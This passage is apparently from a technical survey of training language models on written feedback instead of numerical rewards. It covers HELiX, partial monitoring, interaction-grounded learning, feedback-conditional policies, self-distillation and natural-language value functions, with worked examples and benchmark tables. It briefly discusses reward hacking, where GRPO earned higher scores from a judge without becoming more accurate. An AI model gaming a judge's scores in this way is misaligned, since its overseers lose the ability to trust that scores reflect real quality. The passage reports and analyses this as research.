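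Feedback can also be less useful than a reward. Random text has an infinite transfer eluder dimension. To exclude such cases, Xu and colleagues define discriminative feedback as feedback for which some constant $C_F$ satisfies

$$|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F\, e_a(\eta' \mid \eta)$$

Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses disagree about the reward of an action, the feedback on that action helps the verifier tell them apart. The eluder dimension is an established measure of how hard it is to learn from observed rewards. The paper proves that when feedback is discriminative, the transfer eluder dimension, measured with the penalties multiplied by $C_F$, is no larger than the eluder dimension. In this sense, learning from discriminative feedback is no harder than learning from the reward.

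The coin example shows that whether feedback is discriminative depends on the verifier. A guess of tails wins with probability 0.9 if the probability of heads is 0.1, and with probability 0.5 if the coin is fair. The verifier described above can't separate these hypotheses, so the feedback isn't discriminative. The same words can separate them under a different verifier, which counts "match" as 1 and "miss" as 0 and takes the squared difference between that number and the predicted chance of a match. If the coin is fair and the agent guesses tails, the true hypothesis has an average penalty of 0.25, and the false one has 0.41. The gap of 0.16 equals $(0.9 - 0.5)^2$, which is what the definition requires with $C_F = 1$.

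### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, works by eliminating hypotheses. It starts with all of them and a random action, then repeats these steps:

1. Read the latest feedback, and keep only the hypotheses whose average penalty so far is close to the lowest.
2. Look for an action that is optimal under every remaining hypothesis. If there is one, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the best action under it.

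Suppose two hypotheses remain about the patient. Under the first, the patient reads technical language easily and wants to know the side effects, so summary B scores 0.9 and summary A scores 0.4. Under the second, the patient struggles with long words, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3. Neither summary is best under both hypotheses, and HELiX tries B because 0.9 is the highest score. If the first hypothesis is right, the patient gets a good summary. If the patient replies "I couldn't follow this", the reply counts against the first hypothesis, and HELiX can switch to A.

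In the coin game, HELiX would guess tails from its second turn onwards. Tails is the better guess if the probability of heads is 0 or 0.1, and as good as heads if the coin is fair. The agent therefore doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis.

Under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left( T^{3/4}\, (\log N)^{1/4} \sqrt{\dim_{TE}} \right)$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. When $T$ grows from 10,000 to 160,000, the factor $T^{3/4}$ grows eightfold, so the bound on the average shortfall per step halves. Standard algorithms that observe the reward have bounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and the average would then fall to a quarter.

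The slower rate comes from the elimination step. To avoid discarding the true hypothesis by bad luck, HELiX has to keep hypotheses with some excess penalty. If $\beta_T$ is the total excess it allows over $T$ steps, the main term in the regret bound is $2\sqrt{3 \dim_{TE}\, \beta_T\, T}$. If we know only that the penalties lie between 0 and 1, $\beta_T$ has to grow like $\sqrt{T}$, which gives $T^{3/4}$. With a squared penalty like the one in the coin example, $\beta_T$ can stay almost constant, and the bound improves to the usual $\sqrt{T}$. Discriminative feedback is therefore no harder than reward as measured by the dimension, but the guarantee for HELiX can still be weaker than the one for learning from rewards.

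The theory has no matching lower bound, so a large transfer eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The coin game with the original verifier has an infinite dimension because feedback can never show whether tails wins 90% or 50% of the time, yet guessing tails is always optimal. Xu and colleagues give a similar case that HELiX solves in one step, in which the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards.

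### Battleship and Minesweeper

In practice, nobody can list every hypothesis, so Xu and colleagues have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose three hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and an action for each. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis, giving nine scores. If one action has the top score under all three hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest single score.

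The experiments tested HELiX on two games. In Battleship, the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and reads whether each shot hit. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover the safe squares on a grid and sees how many mines are next to each uncovered square. The agent doesn't see the rewards that measure its progress, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it. In both games, HELiX earned more reward than the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action at a time, and the margin was particularly large in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version that didn't search for an action supported by all the hypotheses.

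HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the simpler method in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The games also test the theory only loosely. The theory covers single-turn problems, in which an action has the same expected reward whenever the agent takes it and doesn't affect what happens next. In Battleship, firing at the same square twice achieves nothing, and the best shot depends on the earlier ones. The games' feedback is also factual and precise, unlike a reader's opinion of a summary.

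The theory's most demanding requirement is that the agent can interpret the feedback. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but a ship's position is much easier to describe than a reader's preferences. Even in Battleship, the model searches for a ship two squares long in one published transcript, although the paper says the ships are three, four and five squares long.

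### Older theories of learning without rewards

Partial monitoring, which dates from around 1999, studies learners that never observe their losses but know in advance how each action and outcome determine both the loss and the feedback. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates it with a spam filter. The filter can label a message as spam or not spam, and a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, but neither label reveals anything about the message. The filter can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals whether the message was spam.

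Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a proof that every finite game of this kind belongs to one of four classes. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits the names of the classes to earlier work by Bartók and colleagues. Regret here is measured against the best single action in hindsight, and its sizes omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Growth of regret over $n$ rounds | Size for a million rounds | Spam filter |
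|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000 | $c$ is above 0 but at most 1/2 |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | $c$ is above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | $n$ | 1,000,000 | There is no "don't know" option |

When $c$ is below 1/2, "don't know" is sometimes the best answer anyway, so the filter can learn without losing much. When $c$ is above 1/2, guessing is always better on average, so the filter has to choose a worse answer to get information. If a reader answers "Thanks, looks good" to every summary, the problem is hopeless, however many summaries the model writes.

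The field's early bound for problems that aren't hopeless was proportional to $n^{3/4}$, the same rate as HELiX's. Later researchers improved it to $n^{2/3}$ and proved that no algorithm can do better on the hard games. No one knows whether the bound for language feedback can be improved in the same way.

Interaction-grounded learning assumes much less prior knowledge. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider devices such as a prosthetic arm that reads its user's brain signals. The arm observes a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives a signal $y$. The hidden reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The arm isn't told which signals indicate success, so it has to learn a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$ that estimates the reward from the signal.

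Simply maximising the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that reads every signal as success would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the improvement over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. If $V$ is the true expected reward, this improvement equals

$$\left(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\right)\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r = 0]\right)$$

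The product is also positive when both factors are negative, as when the decoder mistakes failure for success and the policy chooses actions that fail. Suppose one of ten actions succeeds. Choosing at random succeeds with probability 0.1, so the correct policy and decoder score (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the reversed pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner can identify the correct pair by its higher score. If one of only two actions succeeds, random choice succeeds half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so the learner can't tell praise from complaint.

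The formula also requires the signal to depend only on whether the action succeeded. Written comments break this condition because a comment such as "It leaves out the side effects" describes a particular summary, and two failed summaries usually get different comments. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action as well, but still not on the context, so a comment that names the drug in the trial would break its condition too. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original condition and trains the decoder with an objective that enforces it.

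| Theory | What the learner knows at the start | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Partial monitoring | How actions and outcomes determine the loss and the feedback | 0, $\sqrt{n}$, $n^{2/3}$ or $n$, depending on the game |
| Interaction-grounded learning | That signals depend only on success, and that random actions mostly fail | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Learning from language feedback | What reward each hypothesis implies, and how to check it against a comment | $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ with a squared penalty |

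Xu and colleagues argue that interaction-grounded learning uses feedback only to recover the reward and treats the rest of it as a distraction, even though a comment may also explain how to improve. Their agent can use that explanation because it already understands the language. But if a polite reader writes "interesting" about every bad summary and the agent takes it as praise, the feedback is no longer unbiased, and more comments only make the agent more confident in the wrong hypothesis. A learner like the prosthetic arm starts with no interpretation of "interesting", so it could discover from its random attempts that the word usually means failure.

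## Learning from feedback without extracting a number

After training on trial summaries and readers' comments on them, the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues could write a summary to match a requested comment, such as "Accurate, complete and easy to read." Its training objective contains no score and no estimate of a hidden reward.

### Asking for praise

Training has an offline stage and an online stage. The offline stage builds a fixed dataset and trains on it:

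1. The original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, writes responses to a large set of prompts.
2. A judge writes feedback $v$ on each response.
3. The training procedure puts the feedback in front of the prompt, between two special markers, and makes the response more probable in that context.

In symbols, the third step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)\right]$$

over the prompts, responses and feedback in the dataset. Bad responses are useful here too, because they show the model what a response looks like when a judge calls it incoherent. After training, the user puts praise in front of the prompt and the model writes a response to match.

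In the online stage, the model learns from its own responses. It receives a piece of praise from a prepared pool and writes a response to match, and the judge then writes new feedback on that response. Training pairs the response with the new feedback instead of the original praise. If the praise was "accurate and clear" but the judge finds an error, the model learns to treat the response as an example of one with an error.

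With enough data, the offline stage approaches the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, V(v \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, V(v \mid x, y')}$$

Suppose the original model writes only the three trial summaries, and the judge praises B much more often than the others.

| Summary | Original probability | Chance of praise | Product | Probability given praise |
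|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.34, the original model's overall chance of praise. Dividing each product by 0.34 gives the last column. Asking for praise raises the chance of getting it to about 0.51. The model still writes A about a third of the time, because A was originally twice as common as B.

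The online stage sharpens these probabilities. With a single piece of praise and perfect training, each round again multiplies the current probabilities by the chance of praise and rescales them. B's probability is 0.85 after one round and 0.95 after two.

Bayes' rule gives no answer if none of the original model's responses could receive the requested praise, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to help it produce such a response anyway. They compare it to an image generator that was trained on captions about bananas on tables and surfers on waves, and can draw a surfing banana. A model trained on B's verdict ("accurate and complete, but too hard") and C's ("complete and easy to read, but one of the figures is wrong") might similarly write a summary that is accurate, complete and easy to read. This is plausible, but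 the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

### The number that nobody computes

Luo and colleagues prove that the policy in the last column of the table also solves an ordinary reward-maximisation problem. Fix a piece of praise $v^+$, and let the reward be the logarithm of the chance that the judge writes it. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log V(v^+ \mid x, y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

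Writing out the divergence puts everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, V(v^+ \mid x, y)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals $Z\, P(y \mid x, v^+)$, where $Z$ is the original model's overall chance of praise. Therefore

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, v^+)\right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $P(y \mid x, v^+)$.

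In the example, the implied rewards are −1.61 for A, −0.36 for B and −2.30 for C. The original model scores −1.30 on this objective. A policy that always writes B scores −1.56, because the penalty for never writing the other summaries outweighs the gain in reward. The conditioned policy scores −1.08, the highest possible score.

This is the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the penalty strength $\beta$ set to 1. Repeated online rounds have the same effect as lowering $\beta$, to 1/2 after one round and 1/3 after two. Training on examples requires only the reader's comments, so developers never compute the reward. With human readers they couldn't compute it, because they can't look up how probable each comment was.

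Luo and colleagues present their method as a way to bypass scalar rewards, and it does avoid calculating them. But for any fixed piece of feedback, the ideal policy is the one that a scalar reward would have produced, so a number still ranks the responses. If the judge could write only "Yes" or "No", conditioning on "Yes" would give the same ideal policy as using the log-probability of "Yes" as a reward with this penalty. GenRM scores responses in a very similar way.

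The main difference is that one training run covers many rewards, one for each possible piece of feedback. A patient who struggles with long words can ask for "Easy to read", which might favour A and C over B. The developer doesn't have to set the weights of accuracy and readability before training, but someone still has to choose the wording of the feedback at test time.

The implied reward also measures how likely the judge is to use certain words, which may differ from how good the response is. Suppose a judge calls the best summaries "excellent" and decent ones "very good". A user who asks for a "very good" summary would then get a decent one, even if the model could write something better.

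### One small model and one judge

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano as the judge. GPT-5-nano wrote feedback on each response and scored it out of ten. They trained the feedback-conditional policy on the written feedback and used the scores for GRPO.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
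| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, and the 0.3-point difference between GRPO and the full method is best read as a tie. Training settings mattered far more. The feedback-conditional policy averaged 35.3% when it was trained with one update per batch of responses instead of four.

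The model learned what the feedback meant. After the offline stage, it solved 68.5% of the MATH500 problems when the requested feedback was fully positive and 17.1% when it was fully negative. The original model solved 63.8%. When the requested feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74% of responses contained code, compared with 23% under the positive feedback. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored between 76% and 78% whichever of these critiques it was told to expect, so this control seems to come from the training.

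When the pool included praise for being concise in the online stage, responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest that short responses drew comments about concision, which taught the model to write even shorter responses when asked for short ones. Once the developers removed praise about length from the pool, responses grew steadily longer. They had to adjust the wording of the praise, much as they might have adjusted a reward.

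GRPO eventually earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano than the feedback-conditional policy did, without being more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. The evidence is weak, because GRPO was about as accurate as their method on mathematics and its higher scores came with no visible harm.

The researchers claim that their method works without verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering. This is truer of the training objective than of the experiment. For the offline data, they kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, then picked one correct and one incorrect response to each. They used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the pool of praise, and gave it the reference answer for judging correctness. A letter of condolence has no reference answer, so none of this help would be available for a task like writing one.

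Every result also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on tasks with known answers, while the method's main appeal is for subjective tasks with mixed comments. In the closest test to that setting, casual feedback in an ordinary user's style gave 32.8% on mathematics, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style feedback under the same settings. Vague comments were therefore still useful, at least when GPT-5-nano wrote them with access to the answer.

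### Predicting the critique

Critique fine-tuning reverses the feedback-conditional policy. The model learns to write the feedback from the response, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y)\right]$$

When Luo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-nano's brief comments, average math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that the method can work well with detailed critiques. Learning to write comments like "correct but verbose" presumably teaches a model very little mathematics, and training on nothing else may damage its ability to solve problems.

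The same objective works much better when added to reinforcement learning. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gets critiques during training but has to answer without them afterwards. In each training episode, the model writes a response $y_0$, reads a critique of it and writes a revision $y_1$. Both responses earn a numerical reward $R$ between 0 and 1. Maximising the total reward teaches the model to revise well but hardly improves its first attempts, so Song and colleagues tried two additions.

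The first, feedback modelling, subtracts a penalty for failing to predict the critique:

$$J_{\text{two turns}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(v \mid x, y)\right]$$

Here $J_{\text{two turns}}$ is the expected total reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. If a model solves one problem in 20, a pass-or-fail reward gives it only about one success to learn from in every 20 attempts. With critiques, the model can also learn from the other 19.

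The second addition trains the model to write the revision straight away, from the original prompt. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\left[\left(R(x, y_1) - b_0\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the revision more probable without the critique, and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If one in four first attempts succeeds and all four revisions do, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Comparing the revisions with their own average, as GRPO would, gives each an advantage of zero just when the critiques are working best.

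Strictly, the update should also correct for the model having read the critique before writing $y_1$. The correction multiplies one probability ratio per token, so if every ratio were 0.99, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and more successful without the correction, though omitting it introduces some bias.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The scores below are for first attempts, with no critique available.

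| Task | GRPO | GRPO with revisions | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO dataset | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are largest where the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and are a few points on mathematics. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked much less well, so the explanation in the critique helps. Some of that help may be knowledge transferred from the critic, which has almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner. Such a critic would be harder to find when training the strongest models.

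Both methods keep the numerical reward. In learning from revisions, the critique helps the model find a better response, and the reward then determines whether training makes that response more likely. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a similar design. A judge gives both a reward and a comment, and the model trains on its drafts and revisions together.

### A teacher that has read the feedback

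A model can also learn from feedback without writing a revision. In self-distillation, one copy of the model acts as a teacher because it has extra information in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without that information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student writes a response and receives feedback. The teacher then reads the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in the same response. Training minimises

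$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$, and the teacher's probabilities on the right stay fixed during the update.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model's code does so. The feedback is "Don't include n." After reading it, the teacher assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that extends the range to $n$, and leaves most of the other tokens almost unchanged. The advantage of a token $\hat{y}_t$ is

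$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the token gets an advantage of about −2.08, while a token whose probability is unchanged gets 0. Unlike GRPO, this method could therefore lower the probability of only the wrong figure in a summary. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns, to get similar precision.

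The same feedback can have opposite effects in SDPO and in a feedback-conditional policy. Given the feedback "One of the figures is wrong", a feedback-conditional policy should write a summary that matches the feedback, which means one with a wrong figure. SDPO's teacher is prompted for a correct solution and uses the feedback as information about an earlier attempt, so it should make the wrong figure less likely.

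SDPO computes a separate advantage for each likely token at each position, without extracting a score from the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging these advantages into one for the whole response, which worked less well than the detailed version but still better than GRPO. A single number can evidently be a better training signal when it is based on written feedback than when it is based only on success or failure.

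On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO's feedback combined error messages with a correct solution, if the model had found one in the same group of attempts. In a shorter run, error messages alone gave 39.9%, correct solutions alone 42.6%, and both together 48.3%. Much of the benefit came from solutions that had passed a mechanical test, which is another form of verifiable reward.

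The method also needs a model that can use feedback well. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Results on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on all 131 problems, hiding half of each problem's test cases during training. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

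| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training problems by 18.4 points, measured on hidden test cases, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems. SDPO also led GRPO on these problems at 80 steps, which is consistent with the original result. With both Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps.

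Science questions showed a similar pattern. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B answered 77.7% of chemistry questions correctly with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. Its average accuracy in the four other domains fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. The exception was training on tool use, after which SDPO did slightly better than GRPO in the other domains. The original claim that SDPO generally outperforms GRPO therefore looks doubtful, at least for reasoning.

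One explanation is that the teacher's prompt contains too much information. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 mathematics problems with and without the solutions. The model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 180 times per response without the solution, but only about nine times with the full solution in its prompt. A student that imitates this confident style may stop checking its work, even though it doesn't have the solution. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solutions in view, its score on AIME24, a competition test, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solutions lowered it only to 51.0%.

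These teachers were given worked solutions. A critique such as "One of the figures is wrong" reveals much less, so it may do less harm. In the same study, SDPO did less damage when the teacher was given only the final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning behind it, though the student still scored below the original model on the competition tests.

Several proposed remedies limit what the student copies. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes one that reduces the teacher's influence according to how uncertain its predictions are, and another, RLSD, that uses the teacher only to set the size of each update. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the teacher to turn written feedback into responses that earn a high reward. This training needs a reward, and RLSD needs some other signal to determine which responses should become more probable.

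## Judging behaviour that unfolds over many steps

Suppose an agent prepares the trial summary in three steps. It finds the right report, picks out the important results, and then sends the patient a summary that lists ten times the correct dose. A judge comments "Good" after each of the first two steps and "Fatal error" after the third.

These comments have no obvious sum. Scoring them as 1, 1 and −1 gives a return of 1, so the agent scores higher than if it had done nothing. Scoring the error at −10 instead gives a return of −8. If the worst comment decides the result, the first two steps don't matter. Even with agreed scores, a discounted sum assumes a fixed trade-off between earlier and later steps, which is one of the conditions Bowling and colleagues attach to the reward hypothesis.

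In Natural Language Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), Feng and colleagues pass text from one step to the next instead of summing rewards. The method uses a language value function, a written assessment of how things will go from a given state.

### A Bellman equation in words

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

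$$V_\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The average covers the policy's possible actions and the states they may lead to. In NLRL, prompts that merge and summarise text take the place of the arithmetic. If $s'_n$ is the state reached by the $n$th of $K$ sampled continuations, the language version is

$$u_n = G_2\left(d_n,\, V^L_\pi(s'_n)\right), \qquad V^L_\pi(s_t) \approx G_1(u_1, \dots, u_K)$$

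| Ordinary equation | Language version |
|---|---|
| The value, a number | $V^L_\pi$, a written assessment |
| The reward | $d_n$, a description of the step, including its reward |
| Addition | $G_2$, which merges the description with the assessment of the next state |
| Averaging | $G_1$, which summarises the merged texts $u_1, \dots, u_K$ |
| The discount factor | No separate part, though a summary may keep recent events and drop distant ones |

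In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues illustrate the equation on a four-by-four grid with goals in two opposite corners. They follow the assessment of another corner, three moves from either goal. After one round of updates, the assessment rules out the two moves that run into walls. After three rounds, information about the goals has reached the corner, and the assessment identifies the two best moves. Numerical values would spread across the grid in the same way, one square per round.

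### One position in tic-tac-toe

Feng and colleagues show how NLRL handles this position, with O to move:

| O | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | X | 9 |

O can win at once by taking 9. Taking 3 also wins, but one turn later, because O then threatens both 7 and 9 and X can block only one of them. With a reward of 1 for winning and $\gamma = 0.9$, taking 9 is worth 1 and taking 3 is worth 0.9 if O continues correctly.

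Language Monte Carlo evaluates a move by playing complete games after it and prompting a model to summarise them. In the published example, O wins immediately in all five games played after move 9, and the model writes that the move was highly favourable and that X posed no threat. In the single game played after move 3, X takes 4 and O wins by taking 7, so the model gives O a high probability of winning.

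Language temporal difference looks only a short way ahead and relies on an existing assessment of the position it reaches. For move 3, it might sample two replies by X. If X takes 7, the assessment could be "O wins by taking 9", and if X takes 9, it could be "O wins by taking 7". $G_2$ would add what happened in each case, and $G_1$ might produce "Taking 3 wins next turn, because X can't block both lines." This gives the model less to summarise than complete games would, but it passes on any mistakes in the existing assessments.

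For policy improvement, a model reads the assessments of several candidate moves, chooses one and explains why. The policy then trains on these choices and explanations. In one example from early in training, the candidates were moves 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the model chose 7. The assessment of 9 wrongly described it as preparing a win, when it would have won immediately. At the end of training the model chose 9, but that was the only candidate the policy had proposed. The policy had evidently learned to find the winning move, but the example can't show whether the model had become better at comparing assessments.

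### Results on four tasks

| Task | Comparison | Result for NLRL |
|---|---|---|
| Two mazes | The same model choosing moves directly | Average reward of −11.2 against −27.3 in one maze, and −12.2 against −27.1 in the other |
| Breakthrough, a board game with pawns | Prompted language models | Identified the side with the advantage over 85% of the time, against 61% for the best of the others |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | Prompted models and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | Win rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9, higher than any of the others |
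| FrozenLake, a walk across ice with holes | RAGEN, which trains on numerical rewards | Learned faster and more steadily |

GPT-4o-mini performed every role in the mazes without any training. The gains depended on looking ahead, and when the model assessed moves without it, its average reward in the second maze fell to −33.6. In one example, it recommended moving down into a wall. When the prompt included sampled continuations, it correctly predicted that the agent would stay where it was.

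The maze and Breakthrough experiments don't compare NLRL with a numerical value function. The tic-tac-toe experiment includes PPO training of the same 8-billion-parameter model, but NLRL also used a 70-billion-parameter model to summarise games and choose moves. The larger model may account for some of NLRL's advantage, even though it was prompted to ignore its own knowledge of the game.

The written assessments also contain numbers, so the text is only part of the signal that guides the policy. In tic-tac-toe, each assessment ends with a score from −1 to 1, and early in training all four candidate moves had the same score, 0.9. In FrozenLake, the prompt sets a scale that gives 5 for reaching the goal, −5 for falling into a hole and −0.1 for each square of remaining distance. One published explanation from late in training gives a move's score, +5, the highest available, as the reason for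 preferring it, even though the player would need another move to reach the goal.

NLRL has to sample and summarise new continuations for each assessment, which takes a lot of computation on longer tasks. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to predict a short description of the future. Each training example uses one observed step and the model's own description of what follows it. The model then critiques the action and revises it in response, and the policy learns from the revision.

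The paper compares this method, NLAC, with NLRL and numerical methods on two longer tasks. In 20 Questions, the agent has to identify a hidden object. In the retail task, it talks to simulated customers and changes their orders in a database. The table shows the success rates.

| Method | 20 Questions, 7B model | Retail, 7B model | 20 Questions, 32B model | Retail, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
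| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 24.0% | 52% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 25.6% | 49% |
| NLRL | 25.8% | 25% | 31.8% | 44% |
| NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 32.1% | 56% |

Both language methods beat the numerical ones at 20 Questions, and they differ from each other by about one object in 500. On the retail task, NLRL did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with both models, so written values alone evidently don't guarantee an improvement.

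Hong and colleagues also had another model convert each critique into a probability of success, then checked how well these probabilities predicted outcomes. On 100 new retail runs, they explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 41% for a numerical critic trained specifically to make this prediction. A critique can still be more useful for training than a numerical prediction if it suggests a better action.

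### No guarantee of convergence

The standard proof that repeated Bellman updates find the right values depends on a property called contraction. Let $T$ be the update that replaces $V(s)$ with $\mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. For any two sets of values $V$ and $W$,

$$\max_s |TV(s) - TW(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

The rewards cancel in the subtraction, and $\gamma$ shrinks the remaining difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, estimates that start up to 10 away from the true values are at most 9 away after one update, 3.5 after ten and 0.05 after fifty. The updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

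A similar proof for text would need a measure of distance between assessments and a guarantee that merging and summarising them reduces that distance. No such guarantee is known for language models. Feng and colleagues call their equations "analogical" and leave a rigorous theory to future work.

With numerical rewards, the discount factor $\gamma$ also determines how much a later error matters. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 10 three steps ahead lowers the current value by 7.29. A verbal summary could leave out the wrong dose, or repeat a false alarm in the assessment of every earlier step.

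Numerical methods can lose their guarantee too, because the proof assumes exact updates for every state, and large neural networks only approximate them. But NLRL had its own instabilities in tic-tac-toe. Feng and colleagues found that the language value function produced false assessments of unfamiliar moves and became worse at assessing positions from a few training rounds earlier. They addressed the first problem by considering only moves that the policy already tended to choose, and the second by training on assessments from the last three rounds combined.

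Hong and colleagues prove a weaker result. Under certain assumptions about how the model represents rewards and combines descriptions, a function $g$ can convert the critiques of a fully trained critic into the true values:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = g\left(Q_L^\pi(s, a)\right)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_L^\pi(s, a)$ is the critique. The conversion preserves the order of the critiques. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are difficult to ensure in practice. They also assume that any two critiques can be ranked, reasoning that each has a sentiment that a number can represent. Representing critiques this way is a form of scalarisation, even though the critic writes text.

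### One verdict for the whole run

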